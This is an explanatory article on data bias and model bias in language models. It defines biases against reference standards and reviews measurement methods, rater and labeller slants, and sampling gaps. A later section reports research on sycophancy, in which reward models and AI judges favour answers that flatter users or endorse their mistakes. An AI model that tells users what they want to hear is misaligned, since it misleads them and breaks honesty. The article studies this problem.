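# Data Bias and Model Bias in Language Models

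## What data bias and model bias are

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. People wrote most of that text, others selected it, and others rated the model's early answers, so human habits about which groups to mention, in which roles and in what tone, enter at every stage. Data bias is a systematic difference between the text and a stated standard, such as the real make-up of a profession. Model bias is a systematic difference between the model's outputs and such a standard. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

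Anoop K, Gangan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Enhanced Understanding of Bias in Pre-trained Neural Language Models*, cite a sentence that begins "Two Muslims walked into a". OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 continued it with an attack on a synagogue and with a shooting in a gay bar. The survey attributes this "probably" to islamophobia in the training text. The caution is justified because the output alone cannot show whether such sentences were common in the text, the collectors had picked unrepresentative websites, or training had exaggerated a weaker pattern, and each of these problems would need a different fix.

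### How developers build a language model

Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses most of the text and computing. The training program feeds the model passages from a corpus, a huge collection of documents, as strings of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token slightly more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the next token in the passage. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) reports that the corpus usually consists mainly of archived web pages, followed by computer code, books, academic papers and Wikipedia.

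The product is a base model, which *Controllable AI* (2026) describes as "fluent and broadly knowledgeable" but not yet adapted to any task. A base model mostly just continues text. Someone who types in a question may get back an answer or three more questions in the same style, since both are plausible continuations.

Instruction tuning, which many papers call supervised fine-tuning, makes the pretrained model more useful. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and continue training the model to predict the next token, now on those examples. The classic account, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers and tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts.

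Preference training then teaches the model which of several passable answers people like best. For InstructGPT, contractors first ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that scores an answer to a prompt by estimating how much the raters would like it. The team then had the language model answer another 31,000 prompts, scored each answer with the reward model, and adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. No human looked at these answers, so this step relied on whatever preferences the reward model had learned from the contractors. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". Barolo mentions two later variants, Direct Preference Optimization, which adjusts the model directly from the comparisons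 without a reward model, and set-ups in which another AI system does the rating.

Training can continue after the developer releases a model. A hospital or research group can fine-tune it on its own documents. Updating every parameter takes a lot of computation, so many users train a small set of added parameters and leave the original ones unchanged. Fine-tuning is the general term for further training on a smaller dataset, and post-training covers everything after pretraining that shapes behaviour, including instruction tuning and preference training.

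The proportions have changed since 2022. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports that the largest was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. A "mid-training" stage followed, with the same prediction objective but about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, including instructions and records of AI agents at work. In post-training, the developers trained five specialised versions on tasks, with a verifier scoring whether each version succeeded, and then merged the five. They finished with instruction tuning on some 330 billion tokens, about 2% of the pretraining amount. It matters for bias that roughly 10 trillion of the project's pretraining tokens were synthetic (written by a model), so "human text" no longer describes the whole corpus. It also matters that the model trained on instructions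 before post-training, because this makes a comparison of the model before and after fine-tuning less clean than it was for GPT-3.

### Two meanings of "bias", and the standard that both need

In statistics, bias is systematic error. A kitchen scale that always reads ten grams heavy is biased. If it read sometimes heavy and sometimes light, it would be noisy, which statisticians call variance. Neither kind of error implies that anyone was treated unfairly. A little bias can even be useful, because a method with more bias and less variance sometimes makes smaller errors overall, as *AI biases as asymmetries* recounts.

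In ordinary speech and most writing about gender or race, bias means unfair treatment. Friedman, Brok and colleagues (1996), in *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems*, count a technology as biased only if it "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against some people in favour of others. This definition excludes systematic errors with no unfair outcome and single unfair outcomes that follow no pattern.

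Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" in an older, more neutral sense to mean deviation from a standard. The standard may be statistical, moral or legal, and the same thing can deviate from one and not from another. In the American employment figures they use as an example, women held 7.8% of aerospace engineering jobs and 97% of speech and language pathology jobs. Both professions deviate statistically from the make-up of the population. Whether either deviation is also a moral bias depends on how people come to hold those jobs and on a view of what the shares ought to be.

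Philosophers have objected that this definition is too broad. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, point out that any crime would count as a "bias" because it deviates from the standard of legal behaviour, and so would a poor performance at an athletic trial. They prefer an account from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, on which bias is the violation of a symmetry that is relevant in the context. Kelly (2022), in *Bias*, also distinguishes a pejorative sense of the word from an innocent one, as when a coin is called biased. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing the innocent sense.

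This dispute matters little for the study of language models. The word "systematic" already excludes the one-off crime and the bad day at the trial, and everyone in the dispute needs a standard. That includes people who use "bias" to mean unfairness, since nobody can say that a group gets less than it should without saying what it should get. The usual example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, whose fairness depends on the criterion used. According to *AI biases as asymmetries*, it was about equally accurate for Black and white defendants, which satisfied one criterion. But Black defendants were over-represented among the people it wrongly marked as likely to reoffend, and their higher false positive rate violated another criterion. In most cases, no system can meet all such criteria at once.

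The first step is to describe how far, and in which direction, the dataset or model departs from that standard. Whether the departure is unfair is a separate question, which needs moral argument as well as measurement. Statistical bias can still grow into morally serious bias, as Stinson (2025) traces in *Fuck the Algorithm*. But someone who reads that a model "is biased" can ask for the standard before deciding whether to be alarmed. Waters and Honenberger recommend that whoever makes the claim state the standard and give a reason for thinking the departure good or bad.

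### The definitions

A *reference standard* is what someone measures a bias against. It can be a distribution, such as workforce statistics, or a rule, such as "Changing the applicant's name should not change the answer."

*Human bias* is a systematic slant in what people write, mention or prefer, or in how they label things. *Sampling bias* is a systematic difference between the people or texts in a dataset and those it is taken to represent, so the same dataset can be biased for one purpose and not for another. Danks and London give the example of a self-driving car that has learned only from the streets of Pittsburgh. Its data may be a flawless sample of driving in Pittsburgh, but they are a badly skewed sample of driving in the United States.

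*Data bias* is a systematic departure of a dataset from a stated reference standard, whether it comes from human bias, sampling bias or both. A corpus may mention too few women engineers because its writers tend to leave them out, or because the collectors drew on forums where few women post. The data bias is the same in both cases, but a remedy that works for one may have no effect on the other.

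*Model bias* is a systematic departure of a model's outputs from a stated reference standard, whatever its cause. The definition includes any cause because an observer can establish that a model's outputs are biased without knowing anything about its training or what caused the bias.

Let *s* be a group's share under the standard, *d* its share in the training data and *m* its share in the model's outputs. Data bias is then *d* − *s*, and model bias is *m* − *s*. *Bias amplification* means that the outputs depart further from the standard than the training data do, or |*m* − *s*| > |*d* − *s*|. *Bias transfer* occurs when a bias acquired in pretraining carries over into the model's behaviour after fine-tuning. A *safeguard* is any step meant to reduce biased output, whether developers apply it to the data, the training or the finished model.

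Calling a bias "systematic" also means that it is more than chance variation in a few outputs. Suppose that, over many stories, 30% of the engineers a model writes about are women. In a batch of ten stories, each with one engineer, chance alone will produce one woman or none about 15% of the time. In a batch of a thousand, chance will rarely move the share by more than three percentage points. A few striking outputs, like the sentence about the two Muslims, may alert a researcher to a bias, but measuring it takes a much larger sample.

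### An invented example

Suppose women are 30% of the engineers in a country but 20% of the engineers in a corpus of text from that country. Developers pretrain a model on the corpus and have the base model write a few thousand short stories about an engineer. The engineer is a woman in 12% of the stories. The developers then fine-tune the model and repeat the test, and the share rises to 45%. The table compares these shares with two standards, the real workforce and an equal split between women and men, and gives the differences in percentage points.

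| | Women among engineers | Against the workforce (30%) | Against equal shares (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 20% | −10 | −30 |
| Base model | 12% | −18 | −38 |
| Fine-tuned model | 45% | +15 | −5 |

The corpus has a data bias against women under both standards, but the bias is three times as large under the second. The base model is further from each standard than the corpus is, so it amplifies the bias, by 8 points whether the standard is the workforce (18 less 10) or equal shares (38 less 30). The two results match because *s* cancels out of the subtraction when the corpus and the model fall on the same side of the standard, leaving only the gap between them. People who disagree about what the share ought to be can therefore still agree that pretraining made the bias worse and, if they measure in points, by how much. Ratios depend on the standard. The model's bias is 1.8 times the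 corpus's under the first standard and about 1.27 times under the second, and both figures are accurate.

The fine-tuned model is biased in opposite directions under the two standards. Women make up 45% of its engineers, which is 15 points above their share in the workforce and 5 points below an equal share. These results don't contradict each other, because they are measured against different standards. Further fine-tuning that raised the share to 50% would remove the bias under the equal-shares standard but increase it to 20 points under the workforce standard.

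Taken literally, the definition also gives an awkward result here. The fine-tuned model is 15 points above the workforce share and the corpus is only 10 points below it, so this counts as amplification even though the two biases run in opposite directions. Reporting size without direction is misleading, so a careful study reports both. The corpus is also no longer all of the training data. The rise from 12% to 45% came from the fine-tuning examples, the raters' preferences or something else in post-training, and the 20% share in the corpus cannot explain it.

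Which standard to use might depend on the purpose of the text, and can't be settled by arithmetic. A novelist portraying a realistic present-day engineering office has a reason to want something near 30%, while a school producing a careers leaflet has a reason to want something near half. A general-purpose chatbot serves both, usually with no information about which one is asking.

### Three hard cases

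Suppose first that the corpus is accurate, with women making up 30% of engineers both in the country and in the text. People disagree about whether such data are biased, because they are accurate but pass on an inequality. Under the definitions above, the corpus has no data bias when measured against the workforce and a data bias of −20 points when measured against equal shares. That is probably the most that anyone should say before knowing what the model is for. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, discuss whether an image search for "CEO" should return 5% women, since women headed 5% of the companies on the Fortune 500 list of large American firms in 2018. They report that Google changed its results to show a higher proportion, deliberately making them less representative of actual CEOs. Danks and London describe a program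 that will allocate healthcare and so help to shape the future population's health. Its designers may deliberately train it on data that misstate the present, so that it does not keep an unjust pattern going.

The second case is a balanced corpus that yields a skewed model. This can happen because a corpus balanced in one respect can be skewed in another. Suresh and Guttag compare two hypothetical engineers. One has a smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces. She adds pictures of women until the numbers are equal, and the detector improves. The other has a program that predicts which job candidates are suitable, trained on ratings that people gave to past candidates, and it rates women lower. He also adds more women, but nothing changes because the ratings were the problem and the new records have the same kind of rating. Similarly, a corpus could mention as many women engineers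 as men but still show most of the women in junior posts.

Even if a corpus is balanced on every count, the way a model picks its words can create a skew. Barolo explains "greedy decoding", in which the system always takes the most probable next token. If a model has learned that an engineer is "he" 51 times in 100 and "she" 49 times, greedy decoding will write "he" every time. Under the definitions, measured against equal shares, the data bias is one percentage point and the model bias is fifty.

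In the third case, a skewed corpus yields even outputs. Women are 20% of the engineers in the corpus but 50% of the engineers in the finished model's stories. Measured against equal shares, there is data bias but no model bias. This finding is valid, but only for those outputs. The 50% might be an average of stories about junior engineers, 80% of them women, and an equal number about chief engineers, 20% of them women. It might also depend on the wording of the request. Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid (2025), in *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models*, note that the guardrails on current models often work against open stereotyping but often fail when someone varies the prompt slightly. Model bias is a property of outputs under stated conditions, so an even score on one set of prompts doesn't show whether fine-tuning removed what the model had learned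 from the corpus or only stopped it from appearing in responses to those prompts.

### How researchers measure bias

The simplest measurements of bias count co-occurrence in the data, meaning how often two words appear near each other in a corpus. For example, researchers compare how often "engineer" appears near "she" with how often it appears near "he". These counts are easy to compute even for enormous corpora, but they are crude, because "she is an engineer" and "she married an engineer" add the same amount to the total.

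A common method for measuring bias in models uses paired sentences. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences that are nearly identical except for the group they mention, with one sentence stereotyping a disadvantaged group more strongly than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the more stereotyping sentence a higher probability, and the ideal is 50%. StereoSet offers three options for each context: a stereotyped one, an anti-stereotyped one and a meaningless one. Comparing the first two gives a similar stereotype score, and the third tests whether the model can handle the language at all. This check is needed because a model that chose at random would look perfectly unbiased.

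Görge and colleagues report significant weaknesses in how both benchmarks construct stereotypes, and add that the anti-stereotypes are artificial sentences that people would seldom produce. A model may prefer the stereotyped sentence partly because it is more natural English, so a score above 50% may reflect the test's unnatural wording as well as stereotyped attitudes in the training text.

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, uses questions instead of probabilities. A short passage might mention a grandfather and his grandson trying to book a taxi by phone, followed by a question about which of them was uncomfortable with the phone. The passage gives no clue, so the correct answer is that one cannot tell, and a model that names the grandfather has relied on a stereotype. A second version of the passage adds the missing fact, which sometimes contradicts the stereotype, to test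 whether the model follows the text. This format suits chatbots better than sentence pairs do because it tests their answers.

A performance gap is a difference in how well a system does its task for different groups, and it can exist even when the output contains no stereotypes. Suresh and Guttag give an example from image recognition. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used training collection, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on it did worse on some categories, such as "bridegroom", when the pictures came from India or Pakistan. For a language model, the gap might be between its accuracy on one dialect and its accuracy on another.

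Each of these tests has a built-in reference standard, which its users do not always state. In CrowS-Pairs, a model should prefer neither sentence. In BBQ, an answer should not go beyond the evidence, whatever the real frequencies are, so workforce statistics would not justify an answer that does. For a performance gap, the standard is equal accuracy. Because the standards differ, a model can improve on one measure and not on another, and a drop in toxic language is weak evidence of a drop in stereotyping. When Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but it did not significantly improve on CrowS-Pairs or on Winogender, a test of how models link pronouns to occupations.

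### Older classifications

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum proposed the best-known early classification of bias in computer systems in a 1996 article. As Friedman and colleagues summarise it, *preexisting* bias comes from social institutions and attitudes, *technical* bias comes from the way designers resolve technical problems, and *emergent* bias appears only in use, when the users or their values differ from those the designers had in mind. For instance, American educational software that rewards competition can disadvantage children from more cooperative cultures. Suresh and Guttag later divided machine learning into steps and named a source of harm at each: historical, representation, measurement, aggregation, evaluation and deployment bias. Their revised version, listed in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022), adds learning bias, which arises when modelling choices widen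 gaps in performance.

Both schemes sort biases by where they come from, while the terms "data bias" and "model bias" sort them by where they are found, in the dataset or in the outputs. This suits language models, whose biases are usually easier to observe than to trace. Some of the older categories carry over with changes. Historical bias, which for Suresh and Guttag exists even when sampling is perfect, counts as a data bias under one standard and as no bias under another. Representation bias overlaps with sampling bias but is wider, because Suresh and Guttag apply it even to a perfectly proportional sample if a group that makes up 5% of it is too small for the model to learn well. Deployment bias and emergent bias mostly concern how people use a system and have no direct counterpart here.

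Görge and colleagues quote the closest alternative definition, in which data bias consists of properties of the data that, if not addressed, make a system perform better or worse for different groups. This defines the cause by its effect, so a skewed corpus that happened not to harm the finished model's performance would have no data bias. The question of how much of a corpus's skew reaches the outputs would also be partly answered by definition, before anyone ran an experiment.

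## Human bias: what writers and raters put into the data

A corpus with text from every person in a country, in exact proportion to the population, could still give a slanted picture of that country. People express prejudices in what they write, and they leave out what everybody knows. They also mention some groups alongside certain ideas far more often than other groups, even when they assert nothing about those groups. Even their accurate reports often describe a society that treated people unequally. Later, a much smaller number of people label, write and rate the examples for fine-tuning, and their habits enter the data too.

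### Stated prejudice

Görge and colleagues analyse the sentence "Women can't drive in the rain". It expresses a stereotype, which is a belief about how members of a social category will probably behave. They use "prejudice" to mean a negative evaluation of the category and its members. The sentence's grammar also contributes to the stereotype. The noun "women" makes the group look like a single unit, "can't" makes the failing look permanent, and the sentence gives no circumstance that would explain it. "She is female and can't drive in the rain" conveys the stereotype more weakly, because it is about one person and mentions her sex only with an adjective.

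A thousand sentences about individual women who skidded in storms, with hardly any about men who did, can create a stereotype about women drivers even though no single sentence contains one. Deleting every general claim about women drivers from the data would not remove it.

### Associations that no sentence asserts

The best-known evidence for such patterns comes from a 2017 paper by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, which adapted the Implicit Association Test from psychology for use on text. The original test measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Most people are faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of how closely people associate the two ideas.

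Text has no reaction times, so the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses similarity between words. A word embedding represents each word as a vector, here a list of 300 numbers, computed from counts of the other words that appear near it. Words that appear in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. WEAT measures this similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Caliskan and colleagues took their vectors from GloVe, a widely used existing embedding computed from 840 billion tokens of web text.

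The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as 25 flowers and 25 insects. It also needs two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as 25 pleasant words ("sunrise", "honest") and 25 unpleasant ones ("filth", "poison"). Each target word *w* gets a score, which is its average similarity to the pleasant words minus its average similarity to the unpleasant ones:

*s*(*w*, A, B) = mean of cos(*w*, *a*) over all *a* in A − mean of cos(*w*, *b*) over all *b* in B

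If "daisy" had an average similarity of 0.30 to the pleasant words and 0.18 to the unpleasant ones (invented numbers), its score would be 0.12. The effect size then compares the two sets of targets:

*d* = (mean of *s* over X − mean of *s* over Y) ÷ standard deviation of *s* over X and Y together

Dividing by the standard deviation puts all the tests on one scale. The maximum is 2, which would require all the flowers to share one score and all the insects to share a lower one. A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain the gap. The program regroups the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and finds the share of regroupings that produce a larger gap than the real grouping does. With eight words in each set, there are 12,870 regroupings. If almost none of them produces a larger gap, the real one is unlikely to result from a chance grouping of the words.

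The researchers took the word lists from the original psychological studies and dropped some names that were too rare in the corpus. Every association they tested had the same direction as in people. The table gives some of the effect sizes. By convention, 0.8 or more counts as large.

| Targets and attributes | People | Web text |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers or insects, pleasant or unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
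| European American or African American names, pleasant or unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male or female names, career or family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Maths or arts, male or female words | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science or arts, male or female words | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Young or old people's names, pleasant or unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

Comparing the columns does not show that web text is more sexist about careers than people are, because the "subjects" in the second column are words. An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), explains that the text score is roughly an average over everybody who wrote the corpus, with no way to see how those people differ.

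The sizes are suspect for other reasons too. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) warns that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, citing a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues. GloVe also compresses the raw counts, which Caliskan and colleagues acknowledge substantially amplifies the signal, so part of each score comes from the method rather than the corpus. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that the score mixes explicit with implicit bias, since openly prejudiced sentences also count towards it. These objections mostly concern the size and kind of bias. They don't overturn the finding that ordinary web text contains enough regularity to recover a series of known human associations, harmless and harmful, by counting neighbouring words.

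### Reporting bias

People rarely write that they breathed. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme use the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" appeared about fifteen times as often as "was on time". Phrases such as "my eyes" outnumbered phrases such as "my spleen" by almost 400 to one, although nearly everyone has both.

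According to official statistics, the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006 and 83 plane crashes, even counting every event that damaged a plane. The web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. Someone who estimated the risk of travel from the text alone would wrongly rank flying as more dangerous than riding a motorcycle.

Gordon and Van Durme trace the pattern to two pressures on anyone who communicates. The first is to give as much information as the listener needs and no more, which the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity. Listeners assume that a man has two legs, so people mention when he has only one. The second is to be interesting. Readers care more about the homes that burn in a forest fire than about the chipmunks, so reporters count the homes. The slant also varies by genre, since sports pages and financial newspapers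 over-report different things.

Reporting bias can run against a stereotype. If people call attention to whatever they find unexpected, they may write "male nurse" more often than "female nurse", and a count of those two phrases would make nursing look like a man's job. Leaving out the expected can also hide a group's ordinary life. If a community appears in the news mainly when there is a crime, its name will co-occur with words about crime, even if every report is true and every journalist is fair-minded.

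The same habit appears in current datasets. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied image captions in the training data of models that handle both images and text. A person posting a photograph is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to say that it shows 37 people. The researchers searched LAION, a collection of some two billion captioned images, for words about position, such as "left of", and checked a sample by hand to exclude phrases like "right of way". Only about 0.1% of captions described a spatial relation, while the word "black" occurred in 3.2%. Captions written by language models had similar gaps, so synthetic data did not restore what human writers had left out.

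### Accurate records of an unequal past

Text can also be biased by one reference standard because it is accurate by another. Caliskan and colleagues scored the names of 50 occupations by how much closer their word vectors were to those of female words than to those of male words. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in American labour statistics for 2015. The text reflected the actual share of women in these occupations, regardless of the writers' beliefs about who should work in them.

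A correlation that high shows that the text ranks occupations in nearly the right order, but the levels could still be wrong. If writers mentioned women too rarely in every occupation by the same amount, the correlation would not change. So the figure is good evidence that real inequality gets into text, but it can't show whether text adds to it.

Data can accurately record unfair decisions. Caliskan and colleagues cite a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview than those with African American names. A dataset of those decisions would be accurate, but a model trained on it to predict who gets an interview would learn to use the name. When Caliskan and colleagues ran WEAT on the names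 from the experiment, the European American names were closer to pleasant words than the African American names were, with an effect size of 1.50 or 1.28 depending on the word list. They take this as support for the idea that implicit bias influenced the employers, though a pattern in web text cannot show what the employers were thinking.

### Labels depend on who reads the text

Many datasets pair each text with a label that records a judgement, such as whether a post is offensive. Developers use these labels to train classifiers that moderate websites and filter training text, so a bias in the labels can affect both which posts websites allow and which text later models learn from.

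In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 tweets and the other of about 100,000. They used a program to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (0.35). A classifier trained on the smaller collection marked 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English.

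The correlations alone do not prove that the labellers were biased. The smaller collection was built by searching for terms from a hate-speech database, which could have brought in different kinds of tweet for different dialects. A second experiment avoided this problem by having separate groups of workers rate the same 1,351 tweets, with some first shown a note about the tweet's probable dialect or its author's probable race. With either note, the average rating of whether a tweet in the dialect could offend someone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to the paper, some workers may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. Even so, the change shows that the labels depended on more than the words of the tweets.

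Labels also vary with raters' beliefs, strongly for some posts. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their views. The higher people scored on a standard scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found posts that disparaged Black people (a correlation of −0.57). The more harmful they thought hate speech was, the more racist they found those posts (0.53). In a second study, closer to ordinary labelling, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post, and the associations were weaker but in the same direction.

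The effects were much weaker for posts in African American English. Raters' racist beliefs correlated with their ratings of racism at only 0.09 in the larger group of raters. White and Black raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts, although the researchers had expected them to. This suggests that recruiting more Black raters would not, by itself, have changed these labels much, whereas the note about dialect in the 2019 experiment did change them.

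### A few prolific writers leave a signature

Crowdworkers who write examples put their style into the data along with their opinions. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three collections of questions and sentence pairs that crowdworkers had written to train and test language understanding. In one, OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 questions, and one person wrote 24% of them.

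BERT, a language model from 2018, was first trained to guess which of the most productive workers had written an example. It did well on two collections, including CommonsenseQA, where it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 out of 1 for the top five workers. It was then trained on the actual task and tested on questions by people whose work it had never seen. On OpenBookQA, it was less accurate on questions from all five groups of unseen writers than on a random selection, by as much as 23 percentage points.

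To check whether those writers had simply written harder questions, the researchers moved between 10% and 30% of a prolific worker's questions into the training set and tested the model on the rest. This should have helped little if the questions were just harder. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the model had lacked exposure to the person's way of writing. The gain was marginal on the third collection, MNLI. It has some 400,000 examples and a more even spread of work among its 380 writers, which probably made each writer's habits less useful to the model.

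### What raters like

In preference training, raters choose between answers, and the reward model learns to favour whatever their choices favour, including any slant. Whether a preference is a bias depends on the reader's purpose. Preferring a numbered list is a fair judgement if readers find it easier to follow, but a bias if the list is no more useful to them.

*Verbalized Sampling*, a paper on why chatbots' answers become so alike, reports a "typicality bias" in preference datasets, meaning that raters systematically favour text that feels familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes the evidence for this bias. When two answers are equally correct, raters tend to choose the one to which a base model assigns a higher probability, which is usually the more conventional one.

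Evidence that raters prefer long and elaborate answers is mixed. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of several reward models. When only one answer used a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. They chose answers with technical jargon 54.4% of the time. The paper also cites earlier findings that length correlates with raters' choices. But long or well-organised answers may also be more thorough, so a choice between two answers doesn't show which quality the rater preferred.

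One study used a language model to rewrite answers, making them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer while keeping the rest as constant as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and 0.36 for a reward model. At least some of the preference for padding that people attribute to human raters therefore seems to arise later, when a model learns from their choices.

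Studies also differ on how much people favor answers that agree with the user. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of existing preference data, in which answers that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the flattering answer only about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. One possible reason the two studies differ is that the researchers generated the opinionated questions in the experiment, so raters were judging flattery aimed at someone else, and people may favor agreement more when the opinion is their own.

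For each question, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested reward models with 64 answers that endorsed a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. That share is large enough to matter for sycophancy, the tendency of finished chatbots to tell users what they want to hear.

Raters also respond to things unrelated to an answer's content. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that people given answers one after another showed a strong recency bias, favouring the later one. The paper on *compar:IA* (2026), a French government website that collects people's preferences between chatbots, lists a reply's opening words, and possibly its speed, among the influences on votes. It attributes many such effects to ordinary human judgement rather than carelessness, so they are hard to remove by telling people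 to pay attention.

### Why more contributors do not cancel a shared bias

A natural reply is that none of this should matter in bulk. One writer exaggerates and another understates, one rater loves lists and another hates them, and over millions of contributions the slants ought to average out. For errors that people make independently of one another, this is right. Suppose a rater's estimate of how much better answer A is than answer B has three parts:

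estimate = true difference + shared slant + individual error

Averaging over *N* raters divides the typical size of the individual error by the square root of *N* but does not change the true difference or the shared slant.

In this example, answer A is better than answer B by 1 point, and individual raters' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. B is longer, and every rater unconsciously adds 1.5 points to its score because of that. As more raters are added, A's average lead approaches 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which favours the worse answer. The table shows the chance that the panel's average favours A.

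| Raters | Typical error of the average | A wins, no shared slant | A wins, shared slant of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 points | 58% | 46% |
| 100 | 0.5 points | 98% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 points | almost 100% | almost 0% |

A crowd of poor judges can reach an excellent collective judgment if their only errors are independent, but the shared slant makes the same crowd almost certain to choose the wrong answer. A slant of half a point would halve A's apparent lead without reversing the result, however many people took part.

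Real raters make both kinds of error. *Same Words, Different Judgments* found poor agreement between single raters of text, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and estimated that good agreement would take nine times as many ratings. The extra ratings would reduce the effect of individual errors, but not of recency bias if all the raters have it. A panel can also agree very well because its members share a slant.

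In intermediate cases, raters share a slant with their colleagues but not with everyone. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider raters who work in groups for the same firms under the same conditions. If each group has *n* people whose errors correlate at *ρ*, then *N* raters are equivalent to only *N* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters in five groups of 200 are equivalent to about 48 independent raters. Hiring 10,000 people into the same five groups would raise that only to about 50. The correlation of 0.1 is only illustrative, since nobody has measured it for preference raters. The paper's main hypothesis, that distressing work shifts what raters reward, is also illustrative. If 20% of ratings came from distressed raters, and distress made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a comforting answer, the overall preference would shift by 3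 percentage points at any sample size.

Averaging works when slants are individual. The MNLI result fits this, because there were more examples and the work was divided more evenly among writers, so no single writer's style had much effect. Opposite slants can also cancel. A panel with equal numbers of people at both ends of the racist-beliefs scale might give a racist post a middling label. But that label depends on who is on the panel, and there is no reason to think the midpoint between the two groups is correct.

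Reporting bias is the clearest example of a bias that writers share. Nearly everyone leaves out the obvious, so adding more writers does not correct the omission. Kamath and colleagues found that translating captions from other languages into English did not help models with the skills that captions neglect, which suggests that the omissions are not peculiar to English speakers. Changing the instructions given to caption writers did help. Requests for more detail about the same photographs produced two to three times as many mentions of number and position as an older dataset's instructions had.

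## Sampling bias: whose words are collected and kept

No corpus contains text from everyone in proportion to the population. A person's words reach a language model only if that person has internet access, writes something in public, and puts it on a site that a crawler (a program that copies web pages) visits. The text must also pass the developers' filters. These steps exclude some groups far more often than others. The result is sampling bias, which can arise even when nobody involved is prejudiced.

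### How small gaps multiply

Imagine two equally large groups, A and B. People in B are 0.8 times as likely as people in A to have internet access. Those who have it publish 0.25 times as much text as their counterparts in A, and a filter keeps B's text at 0.7 times the rate for A's. For every 100 pages from A that end up in the corpus, B supplies

100 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.7 = 14 pages

B is half the population but provides only 14 of 114 pages, or about 12%. Only the gap in writing is large. The gap in access alone would leave B with 44% of the text, and the gap in filtering alone would leave it with 41%. The table shows B's share after closing each gap while leaving the others in place.

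| Gap closed | B's share of the corpus |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Access | 15% |
| Filtering | 17% |
| Writing | 36% |
| All three | 50% |

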